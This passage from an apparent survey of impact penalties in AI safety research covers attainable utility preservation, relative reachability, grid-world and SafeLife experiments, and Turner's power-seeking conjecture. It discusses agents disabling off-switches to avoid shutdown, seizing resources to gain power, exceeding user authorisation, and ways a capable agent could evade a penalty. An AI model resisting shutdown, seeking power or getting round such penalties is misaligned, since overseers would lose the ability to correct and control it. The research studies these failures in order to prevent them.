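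Doing nothing is not always harmless, though. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a self-driving car with this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that a designer could replace the no-op with a policy known to be safe, such as following the road, but that writing one takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible.

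The stepwise baseline also removes offsetting that people would want. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from later work by Krakovna, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. If the penalty covers effects far enough ahead, opening the door incurs a penalty for the vase, which stays the same whether or not the agent then shuts the door. Shutting the door may even add to the total penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise break, and AUP penalises changes in either direction.

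Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline throughout and relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent earns reward on every step that the rescued vase is safe, it has no reason to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent disregard other side effects, and some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after its task is done also has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

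### Effects that take time

An agent that compares acting with doing nothing only one step ahead can miss an action's most important consequence. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time the vase reaches the end of the belt, it would fall even if the robot did nothing, so the comparison shows no difference.

Turner and colleagues give an example with an off-switch. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary goal is survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. The discount factor γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch immediately, it can run forever, and the Q-value is 1/(1−γ) = 250.

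It would seem that waiting should have a Q-value near zero, since an agent that keeps waiting will shut down. But a Q-value assumes that the agent pursues the auxiliary goal optimally from the next step onwards, and the best way to survive is to disable the switch on the second step. Waiting therefore has a Q-value of γ/(1−γ) = 249, and disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. (The figure of 249 assumes that the agent earns nothing during the step it spends waiting. If it does earn 1 for that step, both Q-values are 250 and the penalty disappears entirely.)

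This difference changes what the agent does. Suppose that λ = 0.67 and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which it can do only by disabling the switch. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which incurs a penalty of 0.67 and leaves 0.33. With the one-step comparison, the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003, so the agent disables it. With the comparison to shutdown, that penalty is about 0.67, which brings the plan's total to −0.34, so the agent lets itself be shut down.

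To get the second result, the agent needs a model of its environment and must compare longer sequences, called rollouts. In one rollout, it disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps. In the other, it does nothing from the start. It measures attainable utility only at the end of each rollout. By then, the agent in the second rollout has shut down, so its attainable utility is 0. Turner and colleagues used rollouts of nine steps. Their method still misses anything that happens after the last step, so Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over every step of an unlimited rollout.

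Rollouts can make ordinary actions look dangerous, because the simulated agent takes one action and then stops acting. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but can't prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy after the first action.

Rollouts also help only if an opportunity expires while they run. Suppose the factory robot can pick up the key to a fourth door, and the key will stay on its shelf indefinitely. A policy that pursues the fourth-room goal could still fetch the key however long the robot waits in the simulation. Taking it now puts the robot only one step ahead, so the penalty is about 1, even though the goal is worth almost 250. AUP therefore barely penalises an agent for gaining a power that was within easy reach, although it heavily penalises keeping one the agent was about to lose.

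### Losses only, or any change

Relative reachability counts only losses. Some gains are unobjectionable, such as a robot becoming better able to do what people really want, but Turner and colleagues argue that a penalty should count gains too, because people also have to be able to correct the robot. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, a robot that hides in the factory ends up with far more attainable utility than one that stays where it is. A penalty on losses doesn't discourage hiding, because the robot has lost nothing.

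Experiments with the off-switch mostly support this. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. The result depends on how the designer represents shutdown. It held when shutdown ended the episode, but not in another grid world where an interrupted agent got stuck in place. Results for the starting-state baseline differ between studies. All of Krakovna and colleagues' agents with that baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it.

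Many improvements are also changes, so a penalty that counts gains can discourage an agent from doing good, as Krakovna and colleagues warn. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide as it works. An impact penalty would discourage it from using the discovery. If the penalty depends on the total mass of waste, the system may also prefer a reaction that emits a little poison to one that emits a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ corrects that. Auxiliary goals can distinguish poison from oxygen, but the designer then has to specify what is valuable, which impact penalties were supposed to make easier.

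### Five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues examined these choices together in an experiment with five small worlds, in each of which the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. In the first, taking the short route to the goal wedges a crate in a corner. In the second, the agent should avoid bumping into a person who paces across its route. The other three contain the off-switch, the vase on the belt and the pallet. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the experimenters subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect. The agent did not observe this deduction. In the off-switch world, the best outcome was for the agent to shut down without reaching the goal.

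The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, each of which gave every state a number between 0 and 1 and contained no information about crates, people or vases. The full version of AUP used the stepwise baseline, counted any change and compared nine-step rollouts. The experimenters then changed one of these choices at a time (an ablation). They also tested an agent with no penalty and one with the original form of relative reachability, which counted only losses and used inaction throughout as its baseline.

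| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP from the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction throughout | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
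| AUP counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Every penalty in the table protected the crate and the person, so those two worlds show that penalties help but not which design is better. The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests because it had no reason to put the vase back or block the pallet, so the failures in those tests came from the penalties.

Relative reachability failed in two worlds. In the vase world, AUP with a baseline of inaction throughout also failed, and in the off-switch world, so did AUP that counted only losses. The failures therefore seem to come from the baseline and the direction, and to have little to do with measuring reachability instead of attainable utility. Turner and colleagues drew this conclusion too, writing that they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on any change.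 Turner states it without the hedge in the later thesis. Krakovna and colleagues' own tests also suggest this. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did as well as attainable utility in the sushi, vase and box worlds, although they had no results for that combination in the off-switch world.

AUP's main advantage over relative reachability was that it might work in larger environments. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, or 100 million values in a world with 10,000 states. AUP needs only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal, though it was unclear in 2019 how many goals a large world would require. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. With a single random auxiliary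 goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

The discount rate also affected performance. At low values of γ, Q-values depend heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even an ordinary step incurred a large penalty. In the crate world, the agent performed best with γ at about 0.996. Closer to 1, performance fell because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

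### Lowering λ safely

The designer chooses the penalty weight, λ, last. The usual advice is to start high and lower λ until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can fail if the designer lowers λ by a fixed amount each time, because a single step may skip every useful setting and take the agent from doing nothing to doing something terrible.

TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, gives a condition under which the procedure is safe. (TurnTrout is the name Turner uses on the Alignment Forum.) The theorem is about whole plans instead of single actions. Each plan has a utility u between 0 and 1, which is how well it does according to the stated task, and a total impact I. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of u − λI. A plan with more utility and more impact overtakes a more modest plan when λ falls below

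(u′ − u) / (I′ − I)

which is the extra utility per unit of extra impact.

TurnTrout illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays 20 dollars for one hour, and a newspaper round pays 45 dollars for four. Somebody who values an hour at 10 dollars should mow the lawn, even though the round pays 11.25 dollars an hour, because the round brings in only 25 dollars more for three more hours, or about 8.33 dollars for each extra hour. Similarly, a good plan with low impact makes a drastic plan less attractive, because the drastic plan's additional utility alone must justify its additional impact.

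Now suppose that no satisfactory plan has an impact above I_sat and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least I_cat. Let g be the difference in utility between the best and the worst satisfactory plans. As λ comes down, the best satisfactory plan overtakes everything worse than satisfactory by the time λ reaches g/I_sat. A catastrophic plan can gain at most 1 in utility over doing nothing, so it can't be the best plan until λ has fallen to 1/I_cat. The designer reaches satisfactory behaviour first if

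g × I_cat / I_sat > 1

and the left-hand side is the factor by which λ can fall further before a catastrophic plan could win.

In TurnTrout's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of satisfactory plans and g is 0.3, so the factor is 3. If satisfactory plans have an impact of at most 1, the agent behaves satisfactorily by the time λ falls to 0.3, and no catastrophic plan can beat inaction while λ is above 0.1. If the worst satisfactory plan has a utility of 0.4, the factor rises to 4.5, because a catastrophic plan then has to beat a satisfactory plan and not just inaction.

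This result also answers Lindner and colleagues' worry about skipping the useful settings, provided the designer lowers λ by a constant factor. Halving λ from 1 gives 0.5 and then 0.25, which is inside the safe range. Halving cannot skip a range whose ends differ by a factor of 3. Subtracting 0.5 each time would take λ from 0.5 to 0, which removes the penalty.

A designer with cautious estimates of g and I_sat can start with λ = g/I_sat, which is 0.3 in the example, and expect satisfactory behaviour on the first try. The margin alone gives no starting point because it is only a ratio, and a λ of 1 may be safe or dangerous depending on the units of impact. For a designer who knows only the margin, TurnTrout suggests starting with a λ so high that even complete success at the task could not justify more impact than something plainly harmless, such as making one paperclip.

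One reader, Donald Hobson, objected that an AI system might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and would choose it at almost any λ. TurnTrout replied that utility in the theorem can't exceed 1. The theorem fails without this limit, which serves the same purpose as Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on the task reward.

The more doubtful assumption is that catastrophes score much higher than satisfactory plans on the chosen measure. Under the theorem, the designer doesn't have to list every plan, but somebody still has to estimate the ratio of the two scores, and TurnTrout concedes that the estimate will be informal. If the measure doesn't register one kind of catastrophe, as a measure of displaced mass wouldn't register a lost password, I_cat may be smaller than I_sat. Since g is at most 1, the condition then fails, and lowering λ slowly gives no protection.

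In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight while the system is in use, raising it after an observed harm and lowering it after safe actions. They prove a bound on the long-run rate of harm, but consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes because it controls only that rate.

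## Why preserving arbitrary goals might preserve the right one

In the grid worlds, attainable utility preservation (AUP) protected a crate and a person, although its auxiliary goals were random numbers that contained no information about either. The usual explanation is that designers can't write down the right goal, but they can correct the agent later if it hasn't destroyed what achieving that goal requires. Attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, since most goals depend on the same working machines, clear floors and charged batteries. An agent that keeps a set of arbitrary goals attainable should therefore tend to keep the right one attainable too, even if nobody put it in the set. Turner, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described an agent that could be "basically unaware" of the true human goal and "still come out on top in a sense".

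### Harms that goals share

Suppose the factory's only press stamps the parts for ten products, and the robot has three auxiliary goals, each to make a different product. If the robot breaks the press, the attainable utility of all three goals falls to 0. The robot also loses the ability to make the other seven products, one of which the designer may ask for next month. The penalty for changing attainable utility therefore discourages the robot from breaking the press, even though nobody listed the press as something to protect.

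The correlation is weaker for a more specific loss. Suppose the robot bricks up one of the three doors at the junction, and an auxiliary goal gives the rooms random rewards. The goal's attainable utility falls only if the room behind that door has the highest reward, so a single random goal does not reflect the loss two times in three.

Changes that the agent can undo are fairly harmless whether or not goals are correlated. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the agent can certainly return to its earlier state in k steps, no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 loses more than

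1 + γ + γ² + ... + γᵏ⁻¹

of its attainable utility. With γ = 0.9 and three steps, that is 2.71 out of a possible 10. The bound covers every such goal, including the correct one, so the argument needs correlation mainly for changes that the agent can't reverse.

Now suppose the robot's drill permanently damages the hearing of the night shift. The robot can still stack pallets, clean floors and stamp parts as well as before, so auxiliary goals of that kind give a penalty of zero. Random goals that assign a number to every detail of the factory do give a penalty, because the robot can no longer bring about any state in which the workers hear well. But that penalty may be small. If the robot can stand in any of 9 places and the workers' hearing is either good or damaged, there are 18 combinations. With random rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a very patient robot can expect 18/19 per step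 before the damage and 9/10 after it, a loss of about 0.047. With 99 places instead of 9, the same injury causes a loss of only about 0.005, because the robot has more alternatives left.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that proposed AUP, Turner considered defining impact by what humanity can attain, but found that complicated and used the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy. Turner added that this also led to better behaviour. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) contrasts AUP, which protects a single agent's options, with research on whether a supervisor can still intervene in a group of agents.

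Turner also proved in the 2018 post that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other. The theorem covers all computable goals, so the other goal may be one that nobody has ever had. Turner further conjectured that power is useful for nearly all goals, and that for an advanced agent the content of the auxiliary goals may hardly matter. For example, if a robot takes over a factory's only charging station, it becomes better able to achieve nearly any goal, while everyone else becomes worse off. AUP penalises the takeover because it counts gains in the robot's attainable utilities as well as losses. The penalty can therefore protect the workers as long as their attainable utilities and the robot's change at the same time, even if they change in opposite directions. For less advanced agents, Turner expected designers to need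 auxiliary goals somewhat related to the surroundings, such as cleaning and pallet-stacking on a factory floor.

### Acting before the goal is known

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked how an agent should act before it learns its correct goal. In a *delayed specification game*, a human knows the true reward function, while the assistant knows only a probability distribution D over reward functions. The human announces the true function at a random time t. Until then, the assistant can't learn anything about which function is the true one, and its actions don't affect when the announcement comes. A taxi driver between fares has a similar problem and does well to wait near many likely customers.

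After the announcement, the assistant should simply pursue the true goal optimally. Turner and colleagues proved that the expected value of its behaviour, normalised in the same way as POWER, splits into two parts:

(1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + ... + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ,γ)]

Here R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, and sₜ is the state when the goal is announced. The assistant has to trade off reward under R̄, its best guess, against POWER in sₜ. Only POWER matters if the average reward is the same in every state, and the assistant should just follow its best guess if POWER is the same in every state.

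Suppose also that the announcement comes with the same probability p at every step. Planning with hidden information is generally very hard, but this version reduces to an ordinary MDP. The best behaviour before the announcement maximises

R̄(s) − p/(1−p) × [V̄(b) − V̄(s)]

with a discount factor of (1−p)γ. V̄ is attainable utility averaged over D, and b is the state the assistant would have reached by following a default policy from the start, such as doing nothing. This has the form of an impact penalty whose weight is p/(1−p), the odds that the announcement comes at the next step.

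At the junction, suppose the designer thinks there is a 60% chance that the loading bay is the correct room and a 20% chance for each of the other two. The correct room gives a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.9, and the robot may wait. If it enters the loading bay at once, its expected reward is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. If it waits until it knows the goal, it is certain to choose correctly but earns nothing in the meantime. Waiting is better if p is above 1/6, so that the robot expects to hear within six steps on average. At p = 1/6, the penalty weight is 0.2. If the robot never expects to hear, the weight is 0 and it should act on its best guess.

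This gives the penalty weight λ a clearer meaning. Lindner and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that λ reflects how badly the designer thinks the reward might be misspecified. In the game, D represents that doubt, and λ depends only on how soon a correction is likely.

The derived penalty differs from AUP in two ways. It averages over the goals that might be correct, weighted by their probabilities, whereas AUP uses arbitrary goals and so still depends on the correlation argument. It also rewards gains in attainable utility, which AUP penalises. Turner and colleagues warn that maximising POWER may be unwise when people share the environment, because an agent might prevent them from correcting it or wander too far away for them to reach it. The game excludes both possibilities by fixing the chance of correction in advance. The theorem therefore supports penalising an agent for net losses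 when people will certainly be able to correct it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline and a direction remains "more of an art than a science".

They also tested AUP by this standard in the grid worlds with the crate and the person. Each agent acted for ten steps without knowing the new goal. Its score was the reward it collected for that goal plus the discounted reward it could still attain. Receiving the maximum reward of 1 on every step would give a score of 250. Over 1,000 random goals in the crate world, AUP beat an agent with no penalty 780 times, by an average of 15.6 points. In the world with the person, AUP won only 493 times, and the median difference was almost zero. For the goal the designers intended, which included a deduction for the side effect, AUP was ahead by 472 points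 in the crate world and 495 in the world with the person. For the exact opposite of that goal, it was behind by only 2 and 20 points, respectively.

Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds gave such different results for random goals. In the world with the person, a collision seems to greatly reduce the agent's ability to achieve the correct goal while hardly affecting its ability to achieve a typical arbitrary one. AUP still avoided the collision, and so did a version of the penalty that let gains on some goals cancel losses on others.

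### SafeLife

The grid worlds had only dozens of states, while SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has billions. In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid of Conway's Game of Life and can create or destroy a cell next to it. No cell appears or dies on its own in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking close to it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that AUP needed more research before it could work in environments with so many changing states.

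Turner and colleagues tried it the following year. They could no longer give every state its own random reward, because an agent would have needed an enormous amount of experience to learn the Q-values. Instead, the agent took 100,000 random actions and recorded what it saw. The researchers trained an autoencoder on these images, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each image to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for that reward, and the last 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty, as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

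In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for keeping grey cells in marked areas. The *append-still-easy* levels had no source of random change, *append-still* added more green cells, and *append-spawn* contained spawners that produced yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, *prune-still-easy*, the agent earned reward for removing red cells.

The rewards did not depend on the green cells, which stood in for the vase. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. A perfect score was 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

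The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| append-still | 63% | lower than PPO's |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar to PPO's |

AUP's worst result for side effects was in prune-still-easy, where it removed only a quarter of them. Its worst result for reward was in append-still, where it earned less than both PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm without a penalty. A naive agent, penalised for every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in both tasks but earned less reward. That penalty suits a static world, where any change to a green cell also makes it differ from the starting state. In append-spawn, where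 yellow cells kept appearing by themselves, the naive agent usually earned no reward.

A single arbitrary auxiliary goal was therefore enough to protect many of the green patterns. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for a wide range of goals, so a drop for one goal can indicate a drop for others. Another of their comparisons makes this less certain. They generated an auxiliary reward from a random weighted sum of the pixels in a reduced image, without an autoencoder, and this removed 48% of PPO's side effects in append-spawn but few in the other tasks. Either some arbitrary goals protect much more than others, or the agent could not learn the Q-values for this one well enough.

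There are other reasons to be cautious about the figures. AUP learned faster than PPO in some tasks, so Turner and colleagues thought the penalty might also be guiding the agent towards its task in some way they didn't understand. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training, in sets of eight, and AUP's performance varied between sets. In a later round of append-still-easy with the same settings, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many. It still caused fewer than PPO when every episode used a new level. The penalty also does nothing to prevent damaging mistakes while the agent is still learning.

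### Large effects that people want

A penalty can work as its designers intended and still keep an agent from doing good. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, the AI system running a chemical plant would pass up a free way to capture carbon dioxide. A defender of the penalty can answer that this loss is usually temporary, because designers who learn of the process can change the reward to allow it, whereas they can't recall a poison after its release. This defence works only if the designers find out, so Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a large penalty as a reason to ask them. The plant's AI system would describe the carbon process and wait for a reply.

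Another reply is to penalise only harmful changes. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), an agent does this by estimating the values of states in imagined situations and comparing its action with doing nothing. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are.

Even a penalty for a specific harm can discourage useful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one team. Some of these favours damage the work of another team that isn't present. An explicit penalty cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about the errors an earlier change had caused seemed to work better, since it helped agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways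 to carry them out. This gives some support for providing agents and designers with information about side effects instead of relying only on a penalty.

Other tasks can't succeed without a large effect. A robot that demolishes the factory's old wing has to make everything in it unusable. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight corresponds to a ceiling on impact, so an agent won't complete a task that needs more impact than the ceiling allows. The designer can lower the weight λ for the demolition, and the delayed specification game supports a low weight when correction is unlikely. But a ceiling high enough for the robot to demolish the old wing may also let it wreck part of the new one, because a single ceiling doesn't distinguish between kinds of damage.

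Lindner and colleagues add that even ordinary actions have large effects in a chaotic environment. A robot that crosses the yard may change the weather weeks later. If the penalty compares exact courses of events, crossing the yard can look as drastic as firing a weapon, and a better predictor will find more such effects. The robot seldom needs to fire weapons, but it is useless if the penalty stops it from walking. They propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead. A storm on Tuesday instead of Wednesday would then hardly count, provided the robot had not made storms more likely. In 2021 they knew of no working version. AUP may already avoid part of the problem, because different weather usually leaves most practical goals about as attainable as before.

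Their third objection concerns inaction, which AUP uses as the zero point of its scale. The stepwise baseline is a poor standard for a moving car, and a baseline of inaction from the start is no safer if the AI system takes over from a human driver on the road. Overman and Bayati faced a milder version of this problem in text games that had no "do nothing" option, so they used the action with the fewest predicted ethical violations as the baseline. In a separate coding test, they tried four baseline actions, and the rate of harm stayed within 1.1 percentage points of its target with each. A designer who can already predict violations can choose a baseline as they did in the games, but AUP was meant for harms that nobody had specified. Even where inaction is safe, it can be useless. *From Emergence to Reversibility* notes that total shutdown satisfies any limit on risk but fails any requirement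 to provide a service.

### Tests on large learned agents

Few studies since 2025 have tested these penalties on large learned agents. The closest is by Overman and Bayati, who kept the form of the AUP formula but replaced its Q-values with scores from smaller language models, each rating actions for something like harm or honesty. In one text game, the most lenient of three settings cut avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with about the same reward. The two stricter settings cut them further but also lowered the reward. This is evidence that a penalty on departures from a cautious baseline can steer a language-model agent. It doesn't test whether preserving arbitrary goals protects the correct one, because the scoring models had instructions about what to look for.

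One obstacle is the amount of computation needed to measure attainable utility. At every step, AUP needs an estimate of how well the agent could do if it dropped its task and pursued each auxiliary goal instead. A small network could learn this for one goal in SafeLife, but an agent that writes code and uses websites faces far more varied situations. It is also unclear whether training would instil the intended caution. Turner and colleagues wrote that having a formula for what an agent should care about doesn't mean knowing how to make an AI system care about it, which they considered the main technical problem in alignment.

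Most recent work penalises harms that designers have named. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for finishing its task and penalises it for breaking stated rules along the way, such as by changing something without first reading it. In one comparison, this reduced harmful actions about sixfold. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) compares ways of steering agents in text games, including a penalty on actions that a language model predicts to be immoral or power-seeking. These methods need no theory of how goals are correlated, but they do not directly protect anything that the rules or labels leave out.

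Side effects are still common enough to make the broader aim worthwhile. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that language-model agents exceeded what users had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so about as often when the unauthorised action carried a direct risk to safety or privacy as when it didn't. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark that records separately whether an agent completed a harmless request and whether it changed anything without permission. Researchers could use such a benchmark to test whether an agent with a few arbitrary auxiliary goals also leaves alone things those goals don't mention, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

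## Penalising an agent for becoming better at its own goal

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures an agent's power by its ability to achieve goals it isn't pursuing. In 2020, Turner proposed a version for very capable agents. This version doesn't need those other goals, because it penalises the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own. The proposal rests on a conjecture about why an AI system would cause a catastrophe.

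### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An asteroid strike would be a catastrophe for almost every agent, whatever its goals, because it would leave them unable to do nearly anything. The *catastrophic convergence conjecture* states that unaligned goals, whose optimal policies don't do what people want, tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because gaining power helps to achieve those goals. For example, a robot with no hostility towards other users might take over a town's only charging station because it can deliver more boxes if they go without.

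Turner derives the conjecture from two claims. One is that people can do reasonably well in the long run as long as they keep control over the future, because with enough energy, time and skill they can rebuild most of what they value. The other is that an agent normally has a reason to take that control away only if doing so helps it achieve its own goal. Turner accepts some exceptions. An unaligned agent may be harmless if its best policy is to do nothing, and an agent that wants people to suffer would harm them even if it gained no power. The conjecture also does not cover accidents, such as a nuclear war that starts because an AI system mismanaged a power grid. In 2020, Turner thought the conjecture was 70% likely to be true.

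If the conjecture is true, an agent that gains nothing by seeking power has no reason to cause a catastrophe. One reader objected that harm could have other causes even if power-seeking leads to harm. Turner replied that, under the conjecture, power-seeking is the reason whenever an optimal policy is catastrophic, unless the goal is malicious. If so, a designer could penalise gains in power without specifying what people value. Turner expected a paperclip-making agent with this penalty to make its production slightly more efficient, but not to copy itself or build many factories.

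Krakovna doubted the conjecture because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could happen without anyone taking over the world. Suppose an AI system earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory, and one of them escapes. The pandemic might kill most people without making the system any better at designing viruses. A penalty on the system's ability to achieve its own goal would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from letting the virus out. Turner could class the escape as an accident, but the system's designer would then need some other protection against accidents.

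### How real power can grow while measured power stays level

The simplest way to penalise gains in power is to use AUP with survival as the only auxiliary goal. Turner considered survival a good proxy for power, since an agent survives longer if it gathers resources or avoids shutdown. When the comparison covered, say, a week of waiting, the penalty seemed to discourage all the classic AI catastrophes, even though it contained no information about human values.

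A very capable agent could still get round the penalty. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that monitors whether the agent is pursuing survival and, if so, limits it to the survival prospects it had at the start. Attainable utility for survival depends on how well the agent would do if it tried to survive, so the machine keeps it constant. If the agent is a delivery robot and goes on delivering boxes, the machine never interferes, and the robot can take over every lorry and charging station in the country without incurring a penalty.

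### Four changes to the formula

With one auxiliary goal, the original AUP formula is

R(s,a) − λ × |Q_aux(s,a) − Q_aux(s,∅)| / Q_aux(s,∅)

where Q_aux is the Q-value for the auxiliary goal. Turner revised this formula in four steps, which we can follow with a small example.

Suppose the factory robot earns 0.1 for each box and can deliver one box per step. It could spend one unrewarded step seizing the control room for all the conveyor belts, and could then earn 1 on every step. It could also spend a step locking the control room and destroying the key, which would permanently limit it to 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9, seizing the control room is optimal and has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Delivering a box first has a Q-value of 8.2, waiting has 8.1, and destroying the key has 0.9.

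Turner's first change was to replace the auxiliary goal with the agent's own goal, so that Q_aux becomes Q, the Q-value for R. An agent usually wants power because it helps with its own goal, and it can't become better at that goal while its measured ability at the same goal stays the same. This doesn't reopen the loophole even though the agent maximises the penalised reward, because the penalty only subtracts, so the most penalised reward the agent can attain is never higher than its attainable utility for R.

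This version penalises the robot even for the 0.1 it earns by delivering a box, since a Q-value includes immediate reward. Turner therefore changed the penalty to compare only V*, the attainable utility for R, in the states that follow. The agent can then collect any amount of reward in the current step without a penalty, as long as its future prospects don't improve. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this change is safe only if collecting immediate reward is safe.

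For the third change, Turner divided the penalty by V*(s) − Q(s,∅), which is what the agent would lose by waiting for one step, instead of by the Q-value of waiting. Dividing by the Q-value of waiting makes the penalty shrink as the agent becomes more capable, but Turner thought the last gains were the most dangerous. An agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. If the agent would lose nothing by waiting, it waits. The new scaling also helps where the one-step comparison barely penalised the agent for disabling its off-switch. The change in attainable utility is small in that case, but so is the loss from waiting, so their ratio remains large.

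Finally, Turner stopped penalising decreases in the agent's ability to earn reward. Cautious plans often give up some of this ability, and a designer wants the agent to be free to choose them. The agent also has no reason to reduce this ability unless it gets something in return.

The complete formula is

R(s,a) − λ × max(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0) / (V*(s) − Q(s,∅))

where s′ is the next state if the agent takes action a, and s″ is the next state if it waits. The table gives the penalty after each change, as a multiple of λ.

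| Version | Deliver a box | Seize the control room | Destroy the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goal | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Scaled by the cost of waiting | 0 | 1.11 | 8.89 |
| Increases only | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |

Before the last change, the formula penalises destroying the key about eight times as much as seizing the control room, although destroying the key is the safest thing the robot could do. In the final version, delivering a box leaves the robot's prospects at 9, the same as waiting, so it incurs no penalty. Seizing the control room raises them from 9 to 10. This gain of 1 is divided by the loss from waiting, 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, so the penalty is λ × 1/0.9, or 1.11λ.

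The robot incurs this penalty only once, and afterwards it can earn 1 on every step. Seizing the control room is therefore worth 9 − 1.11λ, while delivering boxes the ordinary way is worth 1. If λ is above 7.2, the robot leaves the control room alone and keeps delivering boxes, as its designer would want.

One reader noticed that the new scale has its own loophole. An extremely good option increases what the agent would lose by waiting, which lowers the penalty for every lesser option. Suppose that for one step only, the robot could also seize control of the whole city, after which it could earn 3 per step. With λ = 30, the penalty deters it from seizing the city. But the penalty for seizing the factory's control room falls from 33.3 to 1.6 on that step, so the robot seizes the control room. Turner replied that limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 might prevent such problems, and that experiments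 could check for them. That limit alone doesn't help in this example, because dividing all the rewards and λ by three leaves the robot's choice unchanged.

### The off-switch test

Turner tested the final formula in the off-switch grid world. Under the original formula, with a one-step comparison, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level for any λ up to 1. Under the final formula, it resisted shutdown only if λ was 0.125 or less. The final formula no longer penalised finishing the level, but it did penalise following the optimal route to the goal.

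The agent accepted shutdown over a much wider range of λ, which was an improvement, but an agent that never does anything would also pass this test. Turner left open whether the formula would produce sensible, moderate behaviour in richer environments.

### When ordinary progress counts as power

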